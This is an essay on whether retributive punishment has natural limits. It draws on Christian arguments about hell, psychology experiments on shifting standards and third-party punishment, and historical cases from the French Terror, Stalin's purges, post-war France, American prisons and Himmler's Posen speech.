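Some Christian theologians accepted proportionality and still concluded that many people deserve to suffer forever. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the traditional Christian model holds that hell is permanent, conscious suffering that punishes human sin. *The Evolution of Retribution* argues that no practical aim could justify this. Two million years of suffering would presumably deter almost any crime as well as eternity would, and hell is not supposed to reform anyone. Only the belief that punishment has value apart from its consequences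 could justify endless punishment. In this case, practical aims stop justifying more suffering at some point while desert continues to justify it, which is the reverse of what Lewis feared.

One argument for endless punishment is that an offence against an infinite being is itself infinite. The idea goes back at least to Anselm of Canterbury in the eleventh century, and Haratine and Smith (2023), in *An Anselmian Defense of Hell*, still use his theory of justice to defend hell as retribution. The American preacher Jonathan Edwards gave a very clear version in a sermon of 1739. Edwards, in *The Eternity of Hell’s Torments*, reasons as follows:

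1. God is infinitely worthy of love, honour and obedience, so our obligation to give them is infinite.
2. Sin violates this infinite obligation, so it is an infinite evil.
3. A just punishment is in proportion to the evil that it punishes, so sin deserves an infinite punishment, which for Edwards means an eternal one.

Edwards insists that eternal torment is no more than sin deserves, so he does not reject proportionality. He told his congregation that they could escape the conclusion only by denying that God is infinitely glorious, but they could also have rejected his second step, from an infinite obligation to an infinite fault. If a man owes an infinite sum, payable at a pound a week, and misses one week, he falls short by only a pound. Similarly, someone might owe God infinite obedience and fall short by a finite amount.

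Modern critics attack the same step. *Heaven and Hell, Doctrines of* names Marilyn Adams, Jonathan Kvanvig and Charles Seymour, who deny that any human sin could be infinitely serious. Even Hitler's evil and the harm he caused, though enormous, were finite. A defender of Edwards can reply that seriousness depends on who is wronged as well as on the harm, so striking a king is worse than striking a private citizen. But few people today would give a longer sentence for hitting a duke than for hitting an ordinary worker. Even if rank does matter, an infinite rank makes the guilt infinite only if guilt keeps rising with rank without levelling off.

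How serious a wrong is also depends on how much the offender is to blame. Edwards says that people have no sense of the infinite evil in sin, and someone who cannot grasp how bad his act is seems less to blame for it. Edwards would probably answer that this blindness results from human depravity. But he would then have to show that people are fully to blame for being blind, which his proof does not do.

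Infinite guilt also makes it hard to punish worse crimes more severely. If every sin is an infinite evil, a lie seems to deserve as much punishment as a massacre. Edwards says the damned will suffer different degrees of torment, but over endless time the liar's total suffering would be infinite, just like the murderer's. A similar problem arises over who goes to hell. *On Vague Eschatology* (2008) discusses an argument by Ted Sider, who starts from the idea that goodness is a matter of degree and that justice should treat nearly equal people nearly the same. If everyone goes to either heaven or hell, two people who differ by one small kindness could have infinitely different fates.

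### Why Aquinas separates severity from duration

Aquinas (1947 translation) avoids some of these difficulties in his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologica*. He denies that sin deserves a punishment infinite in every respect, because all mortal sins would then deserve the same punishment. A mortal sin turns a person away from God altogether, and because God is an infinite good, losing him is an infinite loss. But the sinner also turns towards something finite, such as money or pleasure, and for that he suffers pain of finite severity. Lesser sins deserve only temporary punishment.

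Aquinas argues that punishment for mortal sin lasts forever because the sinner cannot repair the damage. Sin disturbs the order of God's justice, and the sinner owes punishment for as long as the disturbance lasts. A mortal sin destroys charity, the love that joins a person to God, and he can no more restore it by himself than a man who has lost his sight can make himself see again. Aquinas also answers the objection that a brief act can't earn an eternal sentence. He replies that no court sets the length of a punishment by the length of the crime, and that a court may banish a murderer for life even though the murder took only a moment.

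Aquinas is right about courts, but a banished man eventually dies, so his punishment ends. Aquinas limits how severe the punishment can be but not how long it lasts, so the total suffering still has no limit. He says the punishment is eternal because the sin cannot be forgiven, not because of how bad it was. A critic who wants punishment to match the wrong can fairly say that this is no longer proportionality.

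Even if all these arguments fail, they show that people who sincerely believe in proportionality can reason their way to punishment without limit. Edwards describes how this might happen. He says that when we hear of persecutors who amused themselves with a child's misery, a terrible punishment seems fitting because we feel how evil they were. If sinners seemed as hateful to us as eternal misery seems dreadful, he argues, we would no longer object to hell. This is plausible psychology, and it applies on earth too. A gaoler who comes to hate his prisoners more may conclude that they deserve more punishment, and still believe he is being fair.

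### Guilt that keeps growing

Punishment can also be endless without an infinite offence. If the damned go on sinning in hell, each new sin earns a further, finite punishment. Suppose a prisoner is serving a one-year sentence, and every year he commits offences that deserve another year. He will never be released, even though each sentence is proportionate to the offences it punishes.

Aquinas quotes Pope Gregory the Great as saying that the wicked would like to live for ever so that they could sin for ever. Aquinas concludes that a man who has made sin his purpose has the will to sin for ever and may justly suffer for ever. This punishes the man for sins he never had time to commit, but courts don't sentence a thief for what he would have stolen if he had lived longer. A man who intends to sin for ever might also change his mind if he lived long enough.

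The version with real sins is stronger, because it is consistent with proportionality and its arithmetic is correct. But it depends on the claim that the damned never stop sinning. If they are free to stop, some presumably will, and their punishment can then end. If they are not free to stop, it is doubtful whether they are to blame. Aquinas makes this problem worse when he says that God punishes sinners by withdrawing his grace and that they sin further because they lack it, since the punishment would then help cause the guilt that prolongs it.

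A prison could produce the same result without any theology if its guards added a month for defiance and counted any protest against the extra month as more defiance. A man who deserved a week could then stay for life, though every guard would say he had never punished anyone more than the offence required. Limiting the punishment for each offence does not limit a person's total suffering unless something also limits how fast he can incur new guilt.

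### Mercy, annihilation and salvation for all

Christians have also found reasons within their own faith for thinking that punishment ends. The most obvious is mercy, giving a wrongdoer less than he deserves out of compassion. Talbott (1993) traces the habit of treating God's justice and mercy as distinct traits back at least to Augustine, and notes that Milton describes a strife between them. Edwards considers the objection that a merciful God could not bear to torment his creatures for ever. He replies that if God's infinite mercy ruled out deserved misery, it would rule out all misery, yet God plainly allows a great deal of it in this life. He thinks mercy is glorious because God is free to withhold it. But if the punisher may always withhold mercy, then mercy does not oblige him to stop.

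Edwards does accept one way for the debt to end. He says justice requires someone to bear the punishment for sin, but this can be either the sinner or a "surety", a person who stands in for him. For Edwards, that surety is Christ, who has settled the infinite debt in full for those who believe.

Annihilationists hold that the damned eventually cease to exist, so their punishment is permanent even though their suffering ends. Aquinas objects that reducing a sinner to nothing would rule out the everlasting punishment that justice requires. Edwards objects that people who no longer exist can never know that God has treated them justly. Like the avengers in the raffle-ticket experiment, Edwards wants the offender to understand, but he treats this as a reason to keep the offender in existence rather than to stop punishing.

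The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heaven and Hell in Christian Thought* lists the belief that God eventually saves everyone as one of the three main Christian views. On that view, any punishment after death ends. In his sermon, Edwards argues against people who thought that the wicked cease to exist and others who thought that their torment is very long but not eternal. So believers who shared a scripture and a belief in desert have still disagreed about whether punishment has a limit.

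### Agreement on the order but not on the amount

People agree surprisingly well about which ordinary crimes are worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research by Paul Robinson and Robert Kurzban (2007), who found that people from very different backgrounds ranked violence, theft and fraud in much the same order. They agreed even about small differences, such as whether a thief had walked into an open garage or broken into a locked house. People may not agree as well about more unusual comparisons. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked whether it is worse to destroy a city through negligence or to wound a single policeman on purpose, and the answer is not obvious to most people.

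Agreeing on which crimes are worse does not settle how much anyone should suffer for them. A legal system could punish every crime with a fine of between $1 and $100, or with 40 to 60 years in prison, and either way give worse crimes worse penalties. Nearly everyone would reject both schemes, since a murderer should not get off with a $100 fine and nobody should spend 40 years in prison for dropping litter. So people have some sense of how much punishment a crime deserves, but it is rough and rules out only the extremes. Some philosophers conclude that punishers should keep to the lower end of the range that seems acceptable. Others think that retributivism tends towards harsh punishment in practice, although the evidence may show only that the two occur together.

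In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998), Daniel Kahneman, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein studied the gap between order and amount in punitive damages, the money an American jury can make a defendant pay as punishment, on top of compensation. They gave descriptions of injury cases to people eligible for jury service. Some rated how outrageous the defendant's behaviour was, some rated how severe the punishment should be, and others chose an award in dollars. People largely agreed on the ratings, which had a fixed top, but the dollar awards for the same case varied widely.

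The three researchers attribute this to the dollar scale. It starts at zero but has no upper limit, and nobody had told the participants what fine a moderately bad case should get. Two jurors can both think that one company behaved twice as badly as another, and both can set fines in proportion, but one juror may choose $200,000 and $100,000 while the other chooses $20 million and $10 million.

Prison terms, unlike dollar amounts, have an upper limit, because no one can serve more than a lifetime. Below that limit, a legislature can supply the missing reference points by fixing the penalties for a few crimes, and judges can then set the rest by comparison. But the legislature has chosen those penalties from a wide range that most people would accept. If a harsher legislature doubled most of them, the public would have no reason to object based on its shared sense of which crimes are worse.

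## How does the list of people to punish grow, and what has stopped it?

A judge who gives every thief exactly a month in prison may still be sentencing thieves on the day he retires. A fixed penalty limits how much each offender suffers, but the total suffering also depends on the number of offenders. Punishers partly control that number, because they decide which acts count as wrongs and whether a thief's brother, or an official who let the thief go, is also guilty.

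Suppose a court convicts 1,000 people a year and each serves five years. After five years the prisons hold 5,000 convicts, and the number stays there. The punishment never ends, but it doesn't speed up either, and most countries have something like this.

A list can also grow because convicts name accomplices. Suppose a tribunal convicts 1,000 people, and each case leads on average to half a new conviction. The next round brings 500 convictions and the one after it 250, so the total never passes 2,000. If each case led to 1.2 new convictions instead, the tribunal would have convicted about 32,000 people after ten more rounds, and it would continue until it ran out of people or something stopped it. A fairly small change in the rules can turn a list that stops growing by itself into one that doesn't.

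### The society of saints

In *The Rules of Sociological Method* (1895), the French sociologist Émile Durkheim asks readers to imagine a society of saints, "a perfect cloister of exemplary individuals". Nobody there robs or kills, but faults that ordinary people would overlook cause as much scandal as ordinary crimes do elsewhere. If the saints have the power to punish, they will treat those faults as crimes.

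Durkheim's reason is that a crime is an act that offends strong feelings a society shares. If people felt strongly enough about theft that nobody stole, they would also be offended by much less than theft. He thought this had already happened with violence. People attacked one another less than they used to because they respected one another's dignity more, and the same respect led lawmakers to add insults, slander and fraud to the criminal law. The saints would never run out of people to punish, because no two people have the same body, ancestry and surroundings. Some will always differ from the rest, and a strict society will call some of those differences criminal.

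Durkheim's argument implies that punishment never ends, but not that it grows. He thinks each type of society has a normal level of crime, so his society of saints would presumably punish at a steady rate. He also describes acts that stopped being crimes. Athens condemned Socrates for thinking independently, and medieval rulers punished the heretics whom Durkheim counts as forerunners of liberal philosophy. A country that no longer prosecutes heresy has fewer people to punish than it would if it still did, even if it has since created new offences.

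### Blue dots and bad proposals

Durkheim's saints become stricter because they care more. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found that people can become stricter merely because what they are looking for becomes rarer. Its seven experiments all used Harvard students.

In the simplest experiment, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For some students, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the others, that share began to fall after 200 dots, eventually reaching 6 per cent, and these students started to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students did this even when the researchers had warned them that blue dots would become rarer, or had asked them to be consistent. A $10 bonus for the five most consistent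 students seems to have weakened the effect but did not remove it. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer of the doubtful dots blue.

Another 48 students judged whether each of 800 computer-generated faces was threatening. When threatening faces became rare, the students began to see a threat in faces they had previously judged harmless.

In the experiment that most resembles judging wrongdoing, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 research proposals. Some proposals were plainly unethical, such as one to have people lick a frozen piece of human faeces. Others were doubtful, such as one to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching. For half of the students, the share of plainly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 per cent. These students then rejected more of the doubtful ones.

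The two accounts make different predictions about a town where soldiers have got rid of the robbers by force. Nobody's conscience has improved, so Durkheim gives no reason to expect lesser acts to be treated as crimes. But the dot results suggest that the soldiers might start arresting people for less, simply because they no longer have robbers to compare them with.

But the experiments show only a limited kind of growth. The students changed their minds about borderline cases, but they did not start to call very purple dots blue or reject harmless research. Nobody was punished when they pressed a key marked "reject". A wider definition may also fail to make up for the drop in real offences. Suppose that half of all cases are serious at first, and that officials condemn exactly those. If serious cases then fall to 6 per cent and the officials also begin to condemn a fifth of the rest, they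 will condemn about 25 per cent of all cases. That is far more than the 6 per cent they would condemn under the old standard, but half as many as before.

The effect isn't universal either. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that research on visual search has usually found the opposite. When people look for something rare, they miss more of it because they become less willing to count doubtful items. A customs officer who hardly ever finds a weapon may let a doubtful bag through. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite studies in which people's standards shifted when they judged the size of women's bodies but not men's. They also cite evidence that the effect weakens or disappears if the remaining examples become more extreme. If crimes become fewer but worse, people may therefore continue to see petty offences as minor.

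### Guilt by birth and guilt by mercy

A punisher can lengthen the list much faster by blaming groups. If he holds a murderer's family responsible, one murder may give him twenty people to punish instead of one. Philosophers build a rule against punishing the innocent into retributivism, but it doesn't protect the family, because the punisher considers them guilty.

Guilt by descent makes the list grow further, because children count as guilty from birth. Unlike thieves, who can stop stealing, the members of a hated people can do nothing to get off the list. The list can still end if the definition of the group stays fixed and the persecutor kills or expels everyone in it. Inherited guilt is endless only where the victims survive and have children, as in North Korea, whose government has imprisoned the children and grandchildren of political offenders.

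An acquittal normally takes a name off the list. But where people regard leniency towards the guilty as a crime, a judge who acquits someone may add his own name, and the judge who tries him risks the same if he acquits. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* quotes a 1794 speech in which the French revolutionary Maximilien Robespierre made this view of leniency a principle: "To punish the oppressors of humanity is clemency; to forgive them is cruelty". Most people would agree that a judge who frees a murderer for a bribe deserves punishment, but the danger begins when punishers treat honest doubt about the evidence as sympathy with the crime.

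The essay also quotes a 1937 toast in which Stalin lengthened the list of people to punish. He promised to destroy anyone who threatened the unity of the state by his deeds or even his thoughts, and drank to the destruction of all enemies, "themselves and their kin".

### Outdoing one another

In a *purity spiral*, members of a group try to prove their loyalty by being stricter than one another. Althaus and colleagues describe fanatics who try to outdo each other with ever more extreme views and punish the slightest dissent. They suggest that some Nazi Party members began with fairly moderate antisemitic feelings, then voiced harsher ones because it helped their careers and dissent could be fatal. These members may gradually have come to believe what they were saying.

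Whether punishments keep getting harsher depends largely on whether officials want to be the harshest or only to avoid being the softest. If every official tries to be 10 per cent harsher than the average, the average rises by 10 per cent each round and more than doubles in eight rounds. No level of severity can satisfy them all, because they can't all be above average. But if each official only wants to avoid looking softer than the average, they can all stay at the same level. Fear can produce either wish, so a frightened group's punishments will not necessarily keep getting harsher.

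As the standard rises, more of the punishers fall short of it themselves, which gives them a strong reason to stop the punishment before it reaches them.

### Paris, 1793–94

Tufts University's *Dataset Variables* is part of a project on how mass atrocities end. Its accompanying labels include "as planned", "defeat", "leadership change" and "strategic shift". Killers who stop "as planned" have done what they set out to do. The other three labels cover endings in which somebody beat them, replaced them or changed their aims. Campaigns of punishment end in similarly varied ways.

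The French Revolution is an early example of the list of people to punish growing by law. On 17 September 1793, with France at war abroad and facing revolts at home, the National Convention passed the Law of Suspects. Officials now had to arrest suspected enemies of the Revolution as well as open ones, and a person's connections or remarks could make him a suspect. Nobles and the relatives of people who had fled the country were suspects unless they had constantly shown their attachment to the Revolution. The next month, the city government of Paris added people who had done nothing against liberty but had also done nothing for it.

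During the Terror, local committees arrested perhaps 300,000 people, and the courts passed about 17,000 death sentences. Counting deaths in prison and killings without trial, at least 35,000 to 45,000 people died. At Nantes, the Convention's envoy, Jean-Baptiste Carrier, oversaw the drowning of perhaps four thousand prisoners or more in the Loire.

Urging leniency became dangerous during the Terror in France. The journalist Camille Desmoulins called for a committee of clemency in December 1793, and in April 1794 he was guillotined with Georges Danton, who had also wanted to relax the Terror. But less than two weeks earlier, the government had executed Jacques Hébert and his followers, who had demanded more severity. If this had been only a purity spiral, Hébert's severity should have kept him safe. The government was evidently getting rid of its rivals on both sides.

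On 10 June 1794, after attempts on the lives of Robespierre and another leader, the Convention passed the Law of 22 Prairial. The law allowed the revolutionary tribunal in Paris only to acquit people or condemn them to death, and it denied the accused lawyers. It also counted those who spread false news or discouragement as "enemies of the people". The tribunal sent about 1,250 people to the guillotine in the fifteen months before the law and nearly 1,400 in the seven weeks after it. The government had already crushed most of the large revolts, so it was widening the definition of an enemy as open enemies became rarer, much as the students did with the dots, although the assassination attempts are a simpler explanation.

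On 26 July, Robespierre told the Convention that some of its members were part of a new conspiracy, but he refused to name them all, so any deputy could imagine himself on the list. The next day the Convention ordered his arrest, and on 28 July he went to the guillotine with 21 of his allies. The Convention repealed the Law of 22 Prairial on 1 August.

The deputies who brought Robespierre down stopped the executions mainly because they were afraid of being next. Mercy is an unlikely motive, since some of them had been among the harshest agents of the Terror in the provinces. A major victory over the Austrians in June had also made it harder to argue that the country still needed emergency justice.

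Punishment continued after Robespierre fell, but its targets were now those who had carried out the Terror. The tribunal executed Carrier in December 1794. In 1795 armed bands, which included many relatives of the Terror's victims, killed several hundred people connected with it, mostly in the south and largely for revenge. In 1799 the Law of Hostages brought back a form of guilt by association. Under it, local authorities drew up lists of suspect notables who would answer for certain crimes in their district. Many local officials enforced the law badly because they sympathized with these people or did not want trouble with their neighbours. Such ties may be a weak restraint, but here they limited punishment that the law allowed. The law lasted about four months, until Napoleon took power.

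### Stalin's quotas, 1937–38

The Soviet secret police, the NKVD, began its largest campaign with a finite list. On 30 July 1937 its head, Nikolai Yezhov, signed Order No. 00447 against former kulaks (better-off peasants), criminals and other "anti-Soviet elements". The order gave each region a quota. In all, the police were to shoot about 76,000 people and send about 193,000 to camps within four months.

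A quota does not limit punishment if the people who must fill it can ask to raise it. Moscow fixed the number of people to shoot in a region before the local police had decided who they were. A regional chief could not exceed his quota on his own authority, but he could ask Moscow for a bigger one, and many did. Asking for more showed vigilance, while a chief who fell short could seem to be protecting enemies. The campaign lasted more than fifteen months instead of four. By the end, three-man boards had sentenced about 767,000 people under this order alone, about 387,000 of them to death, which was five times the original quota for executions.

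Other orders extended punishment to people because of their nationality or marriage. In an operation against supposed Polish spies, the police sentenced about 140,000 people, most of them ethnic Poles, and shot about 111,000. Under another order, the wives of convicted "traitors" were sent to camps for five to eight years. The police also tortured suspects until they confessed to imaginary treason and named accomplices. Each arrest could then easily lead to more than one other, so the list could keep growing on its own.

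According to the NKVD's own records, it shot about 682,000 people in 1937 and 1938. On 17 November 1938, Stalin and his premier, Vyacheslav Molotov, signed a decree that banned the mass operations and abolished the boards. Executions fell from about 329,000 in 1938 to about 2,600 in 1939. A decree probably would not have stopped the police so fast if they had been acting on an insatiable wish of their own to punish.

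Stalin's reasons for stopping are less clear. The decree praised the police for crushing the enemies of the people, as if the work was nearly complete, but it also blamed the abuses on enemies who had got into the police. Yezhov lost his post that month, and the state executed him in 1940. The purge had by then stripped the army, the party and industry of experienced people, and this damage may well have been one reason he stopped. The punishers had as much reason to be afraid as the deputies in Paris, but they had no assembly where they could turn on their leader together.

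It is also doubtful how much of this was punishment. Many historians think Stalin wanted to remove possible traitors before a war. If so, most of the victims were killed for what they might do in the future. The government also reopened the list later. In February 1944, the police deported nearly half a million Chechens and Ingush, whom the government accused as whole peoples of helping the Germans.

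### France forgives its collaborators, mostly

The punishment of French people who had helped the German occupiers began in anger. Resistance fighters and crowds killed about 9,000 suspected collaborators, most of them before or during the liberation of 1944. They also shaved the heads of about 20,000 women, many of whom they accused of sleeping with Germans.

Charles de Gaulle's provisional government then set up special courts, and in August 1944 it created a new offence called national indignity. The offence covered support for the collaborationist regime, including acts that had been legal at the time. This meant more people could be punished, but the penalty was fairly mild. Those convicted lost the right to vote and hold public office, and could not work in certain professions. The courts could therefore condemn minor collaborators without sending them to prison.

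The authorities opened more than 300,000 files. The courts passed nearly 6,800 death sentences, more than half of them on people who were not in court, and the state carried out fewer than 800. Nearly 50,000 people lost their civic rights for national indignity.

Then the anger faded. A man who might have been executed for an act in 1944 often got a few years in prison for it by 1947. France held about 40,000 collaborators in prison in 1945, about 13,000 at the end of 1948 and about 4,000 at the start of 1951. Parliament passed broad amnesties in 1951 and 1953. Sixty-two collaborators remained in prison in 1956, and none by 1964.

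The 1953 amnesty for collaborators is strong evidence against the idea that moralized punishment has no natural end. Most deputies thought that the country had punished enough. Nobody had overthrown the punishers, and prison costs were not the main issue. Nor had Parliament decided that the collaborators were innocent, since the law stated that the amnesty did not clear their names or criticize the people who had judged them. The courts also became milder as their work went on, whereas Levari's students became stricter as bad cases ran out.

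But politics helped the amnesties pass. The Cold War had given the right and centre a new enemy in the Communists, who opposed amnesty, and some politicians wanted the votes of former supporters of the old regime. A majority in Parliament also can't speak for the families of people whom collaborators had sent to their deaths. The votes don't show how many people felt justice was done and how many were just tired of the subject.

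Anger over the worst crimes came back. The French parliament abolished the time limit on prosecuting crimes against humanity in 1964. In 1972 there was an outcry when the public learned that President Georges Pompidou had pardoned Paul Touvier, a leader of the collaborationist militia. A court sentenced Touvier to life in prison in 1994. Maurice Papon, an official who had helped to deport Jews, was convicted in 1998, more than fifty years after the events. But these trials involved a handful of men, not tens of thousands. The wish to punish lasted longest for the gravest crimes, as one would expect of people who believe in proportionality.

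### American prisons

The United States held about 200,000 people in state and federal prisons in the early 1970s and about 1.6 million in 2009. This growth took place over nearly forty years, under elected governments and with ordinary trials, unlike the Terror or the purge.

Legislators changed the penalties as well as the offences. In 1986 Congress set a minimum of five years in prison for dealing in five grams of crack cocaine, the same as for 500 grams of powder cocaine. In 1994 California adopted a "three strikes" law, under which someone with two earlier convictions for serious or violent crimes could get 25 years to life for any third felony. One man received that sentence for stealing three golf clubs. Minimum sentences made it unlawful, though not criminal, for judges to be more lenient.

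Many politicians competed to be harsh on crime partly to win elections, whatever they thought criminals deserved. In the 1988 presidential campaign, Republicans attacked Massachusetts governor Michael Dukakis over a murderer who had committed rape while on leave from a prison in the state. Many candidates concluded that it was safer to be too harsh than too mild.

The US rate of violent crime peaked in 1991 and had fallen by more than 40 per cent by 2009, while the number of prisoners roughly doubled. Legislators had passed many of the harshest laws when violence was rising or close to its peak, and the long sentences kept prisoner numbers rising after crime had dropped. That timing does not fit the society of saints, where people punish smaller faults as serious ones disappear. Once crime had been low for some years, the rules became milder. In 2010 Congress reduced the sentencing gap between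 crack and powdered cocaine from 100 to 1 to 18 to 1, and in 2012 Californians voted to reserve the third strike mostly for serious or violent crimes.

By 2022 the number of prisoners had fallen to about 1.2 million, partly because the pandemic slowed the courts and led some states to release people early. Cost was already a concern, especially after the 2008 recession shrank state budgets. In 2011 the Supreme Court upheld an order for California to reduce crowding in its prisons, where prisoners were dying needlessly because medical care was so bad. Public opinion had also softened, with support for the death penalty for murder falling in Gallup's polls from 80 per cent in 1994 to just over half in 2024. These changes overlapped, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

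The American case suggests that a democracy can reach a limit on punishment, but that the limit may be high. The country still had about six times as many prisoners in 2022 as in the early 1970s, though its population had grown by only about 60 per cent. The case is also weak evidence about punishing people because they deserve it, since many supporters of long sentences wanted to deter criminals or keep them off the streets.

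### Eight of the ten worst atrocities

The largest set of cases comes from *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which counts ideological fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. Of the other two, it attributes King Leopold's rule in the Congo mainly to greed and the First World War mainly to rivalry between states. Across a wider set of events with more than 500,000 deaths each, fanatical actors account for 69 per cent of the deaths, or 174 million people, and non-fanatical actors for 16 per cent.

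Althaus and colleagues classed an atrocity in the top ten as fanatical if it involved totalitarian communism, fascist ethno-nationalism or religious fundamentalism. They counted fanaticism as a major driver only if they judged it to be among the handful of most important causes. They say they are not historians and remain unsure about many of the cases.

They counted only intentional killing. They included the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s because they think Stalin made it worse on purpose, but left out the famines in British India, with 25 to 30 million deaths, and the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, with about 30 million. Their figure for the Taiping Rebellion, led by a self-proclaimed messiah in nineteenth-century China, includes deaths from hunger and disease, and they estimate that only about half of the dead died by violence. They also split the Second World War into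 three entries. If they had adjusted the death tolls for the size of the world's population, the Napoleonic Wars would probably have entered the top ten, and the number of fanatical entries would have dropped from eight to seven.

None of these choices seems likely to overturn the main finding, that fanatics were involved in most of the worst killing. But that finding is about fanaticism rather than the wish to punish, and a fanatic can also kill people because they are in the way, because he fears them or because he wants their land. *Isolating the Roles of Religion Ethnicity and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (Eswaran, 2021) models the atrocities of the past two centuries as attempts to gain territory, made worse by a sense of "us" and "them". Religion, ethnicity and ideology were all associated with atrocities in the data. The model can explain a great deal of killing without assuming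 that anyone believed the victims deserved it.

Millions of the dead in the count were soldiers, whose killers often did not think them guilty of anything. Some of the clearest examples of punishment are too small to appear. The essay's broader list starts at 100,000 deaths, which excludes the Terror, with 35,000 to 45,000, and the French purge of collaborators. American prisons do not belong on a list of death tolls.

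Deaths are also a poor measure of a wish to make people suffer, because a punisher who wants the guilty to suffer for as long as possible has a reason to keep them alive. Althaus and colleagues accept that a death toll can miss extreme suffering, citing North Korea, where the regime has killed "only" a few hundred thousand people in recent decades but subjects political prisoners to torture and forced labour in camps.

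## Can punishing from duty be told apart from enjoying it?

Robespierre presented the guillotine as a duty to humanity. He may have believed this, or he may have enjoyed sending his rivals there and used duty as a justification. The argument fails if the two motives are really one, because people who say they punish from duty but do it for enjoyment will stop when they no longer enjoy it.

Watching someone punish seldom shows whether he acts from duty or enjoys it, but a dutiful punisher and a sadist should behave differently when the circumstances change. Someone who acts from duty should be willing to give something up to punish a wrong that did him no harm, and he should lose interest in punishing a prisoner he learns is innocent, while a sadist would have no reason to stop.

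### Paying to punish a stranger

*Third-party punishment and social norms* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2004) reports the best-known experiments on third-party punishment, which took place in Zurich. One student received 100 points and could give up to half of them to a second student, who had none. A third student had 50 points and could spend them to punish the first, who lost three points for each one spent. The points were worth money. Everyone was anonymous and played only once, so the third student had nothing to gain by punishing.

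About 60 per cent of the 22 third parties punished the first student at each gift below an equal split. If he gave nothing, they spent 14 points on average, which took 42 from him. That still left him with 58 points, compared with 50 from an equal split. In another game, where two players could both gain by passing their points to each other, up to about 60 per cent of third parties punished a player who failed to cooperate.

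Envy could also explain this punishment, though it looks like duty. The third student had 50 points, and the first had more than that unless he gave half away. Fehr and Fischbacher point out that some economic theories predict this punishment just from people's dislike of having less than someone else.

Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough (2013), in *Do humans really punish altruistically?*, suspect that the design of third-party punishment games produces much of the punishment. The third party can only punish or do nothing, so even a careless answer counts as punishment. He knows that the victim will see the result, and he may want to look fair or tough. He also has to say in advance what he would do about each possible gift, and people are bad at predicting how they will feel. The questions differ only in how mean the first player is, which hints that the answers should differ too. The evidence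 that third parties are angry came from imagined cases, and people who report anger often report envy as well.

Their own experiment, with 315 students in Miami, avoided these problems. Three players had $5 each. In the first round, one of them, actually a computer program, took either $4 or nothing from another, while the student was either the victim or a witness. In the second round, each player got a fresh $5. The student could give the first player money, do nothing, or pay to destroy some of that player's money, at 25 cents per dollar. Nobody else would see the choice.

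Of the 61 victims who had lost $4, 13 destroyed at least $4, enough to cancel the taker's profit. Only 2 of the 65 witnesses did so, though 11 paid something. The witnesses thought the taking was as wrong as the victims did. But once the researchers allowed for envy, the witnesses were no angrier than students who had watched a fair round. They mostly envied the taker, who had finished the round with $9. Another 45 witnesses, who started with $9, felt less envy, and they did not punish significantly either.

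When the researchers described the game to adults online, 16 per cent of those asked to imagine being the witness said they would destroy at least $4, but 3 per cent of real witnesses did so.

This is a problem for the claim that many people feel a duty to punish. People in the diary study reported wishes without having to give anything up, and a duty is weak if someone won't pay a dollar to fulfill it. But Pedersen and colleagues changed several features at once, so they cannot tell which of them mattered. The wrong was also trivial, and a person who won't spend a dollar over a stranger's lost $4 may gladly pay taxes to keep a murderer in prison. The dispute continues, and *Children’s Third-Party Punishment Reveals a Genuine Concern for Fairness and Justice* (2026) takes the other side.

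### A bonus for punishing

Money would give a sadist a second reason to hurt people, but it can make punishers less willing to punish. In *Material Benefits Crowd Out Moralistic Punishment* (2022), Tage Rai ran four experiments with 1,495 American adults and found that a cash bonus for punishing unfair offers to someone else cut people's willingness to do it nearly in half. People who judged imaginary cases thought that punishers who accepted payment had worse characters and that their punishments were less acceptable.

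In UC San Diego's *Study Suggests People Hurt Other People to Signal Their Own Goodness*, Rai argues that people punish to show that they are good, and that being paid for it makes them look greedy instead. The people being punished seem to agree. *Profitable Third-Party Punishment Destabilizes Cooperation* reports that they distrust punishers who profit, and that cooperation falls as soon as punishing becomes profitable.

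These results are evidence against simple enjoyment, but duty doesn't explain them well either. A judge who believes he must sentence a thief still believes it when he is paid to do so. If Rai's participants had felt bound to punish, the bonus should not have stopped them. They became willing again when the payment was large enough, or when Rai told them that punishing for money still showed virtue. A wish to look good, perhaps to themselves as well as to others, explains this better than either duty or cruelty.

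Someone who punishes to win his neighbours' admiration needs no pleasure in suffering, so boredom with cruelty will not stop him. He may stop when they no longer admire him for it, but this hardly restrains him in a town that applauds harshness, as it would in one that dislikes it.

### "Decent" men at Posen

On 4 October 1943, Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, spoke for three hours to its senior officers in Posen, a Polish city under German rule. In this notorious speech, part of which appears in *Excerpt from Himmler’s Speech to the SS-Gruppenführer at Posen (October 4, 1943)*, he spoke openly of exterminating the Jews and presented this mass murder as a hard duty. He said most of his listeners knew what it was to see a hundred corpses lying together, or a thousand. They had endured this, he said, and apart from some cases of human weakness they had stayed "decent".

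Himmler called the SS decent partly because they had not profited from the killing. He said that they had a moral right and a duty to kill, but no right to keep even a watch or a cigarette from the dead, and he threatened to execute thieves. He also mocked Germans who approved of the policy but each wanted to spare one "good" Jew. Like Bentham's fanatic, who thinks it a merit to trample on philanthropy, Himmler treated pity as a temptation that his men should be proud of resisting.

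The SS wrote the difference between the motives into its rules. In October 1942 Himmler decided that men who shot Jews without orders would normally go free if their motives were political, but would face trial if their motives were selfish, sadistic or sexual. In May 1943 an SS court sentenced Max Täubner, an officer who had organized massacres in Ukraine, to ten years in prison. The judges said they were not punishing him for killing Jews, but objected to his cruelty, which they called unworthy of a German man and an SS officer, and to the photographs he had taken and shown to others.

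SS judges also prosecuted some camp staff while the SS was killing enormous numbers of prisoners with official authorization. They condemned Karl-Otto Koch, a former commandant of Buchenwald, for embezzlement and for the murder of prisoners who could have testified against him, and the SS shot him in April 1945. They tried Maximilian Grabner, who had run the political department at Auschwitz, for killing prisoners without authorization, but never reached a verdict.

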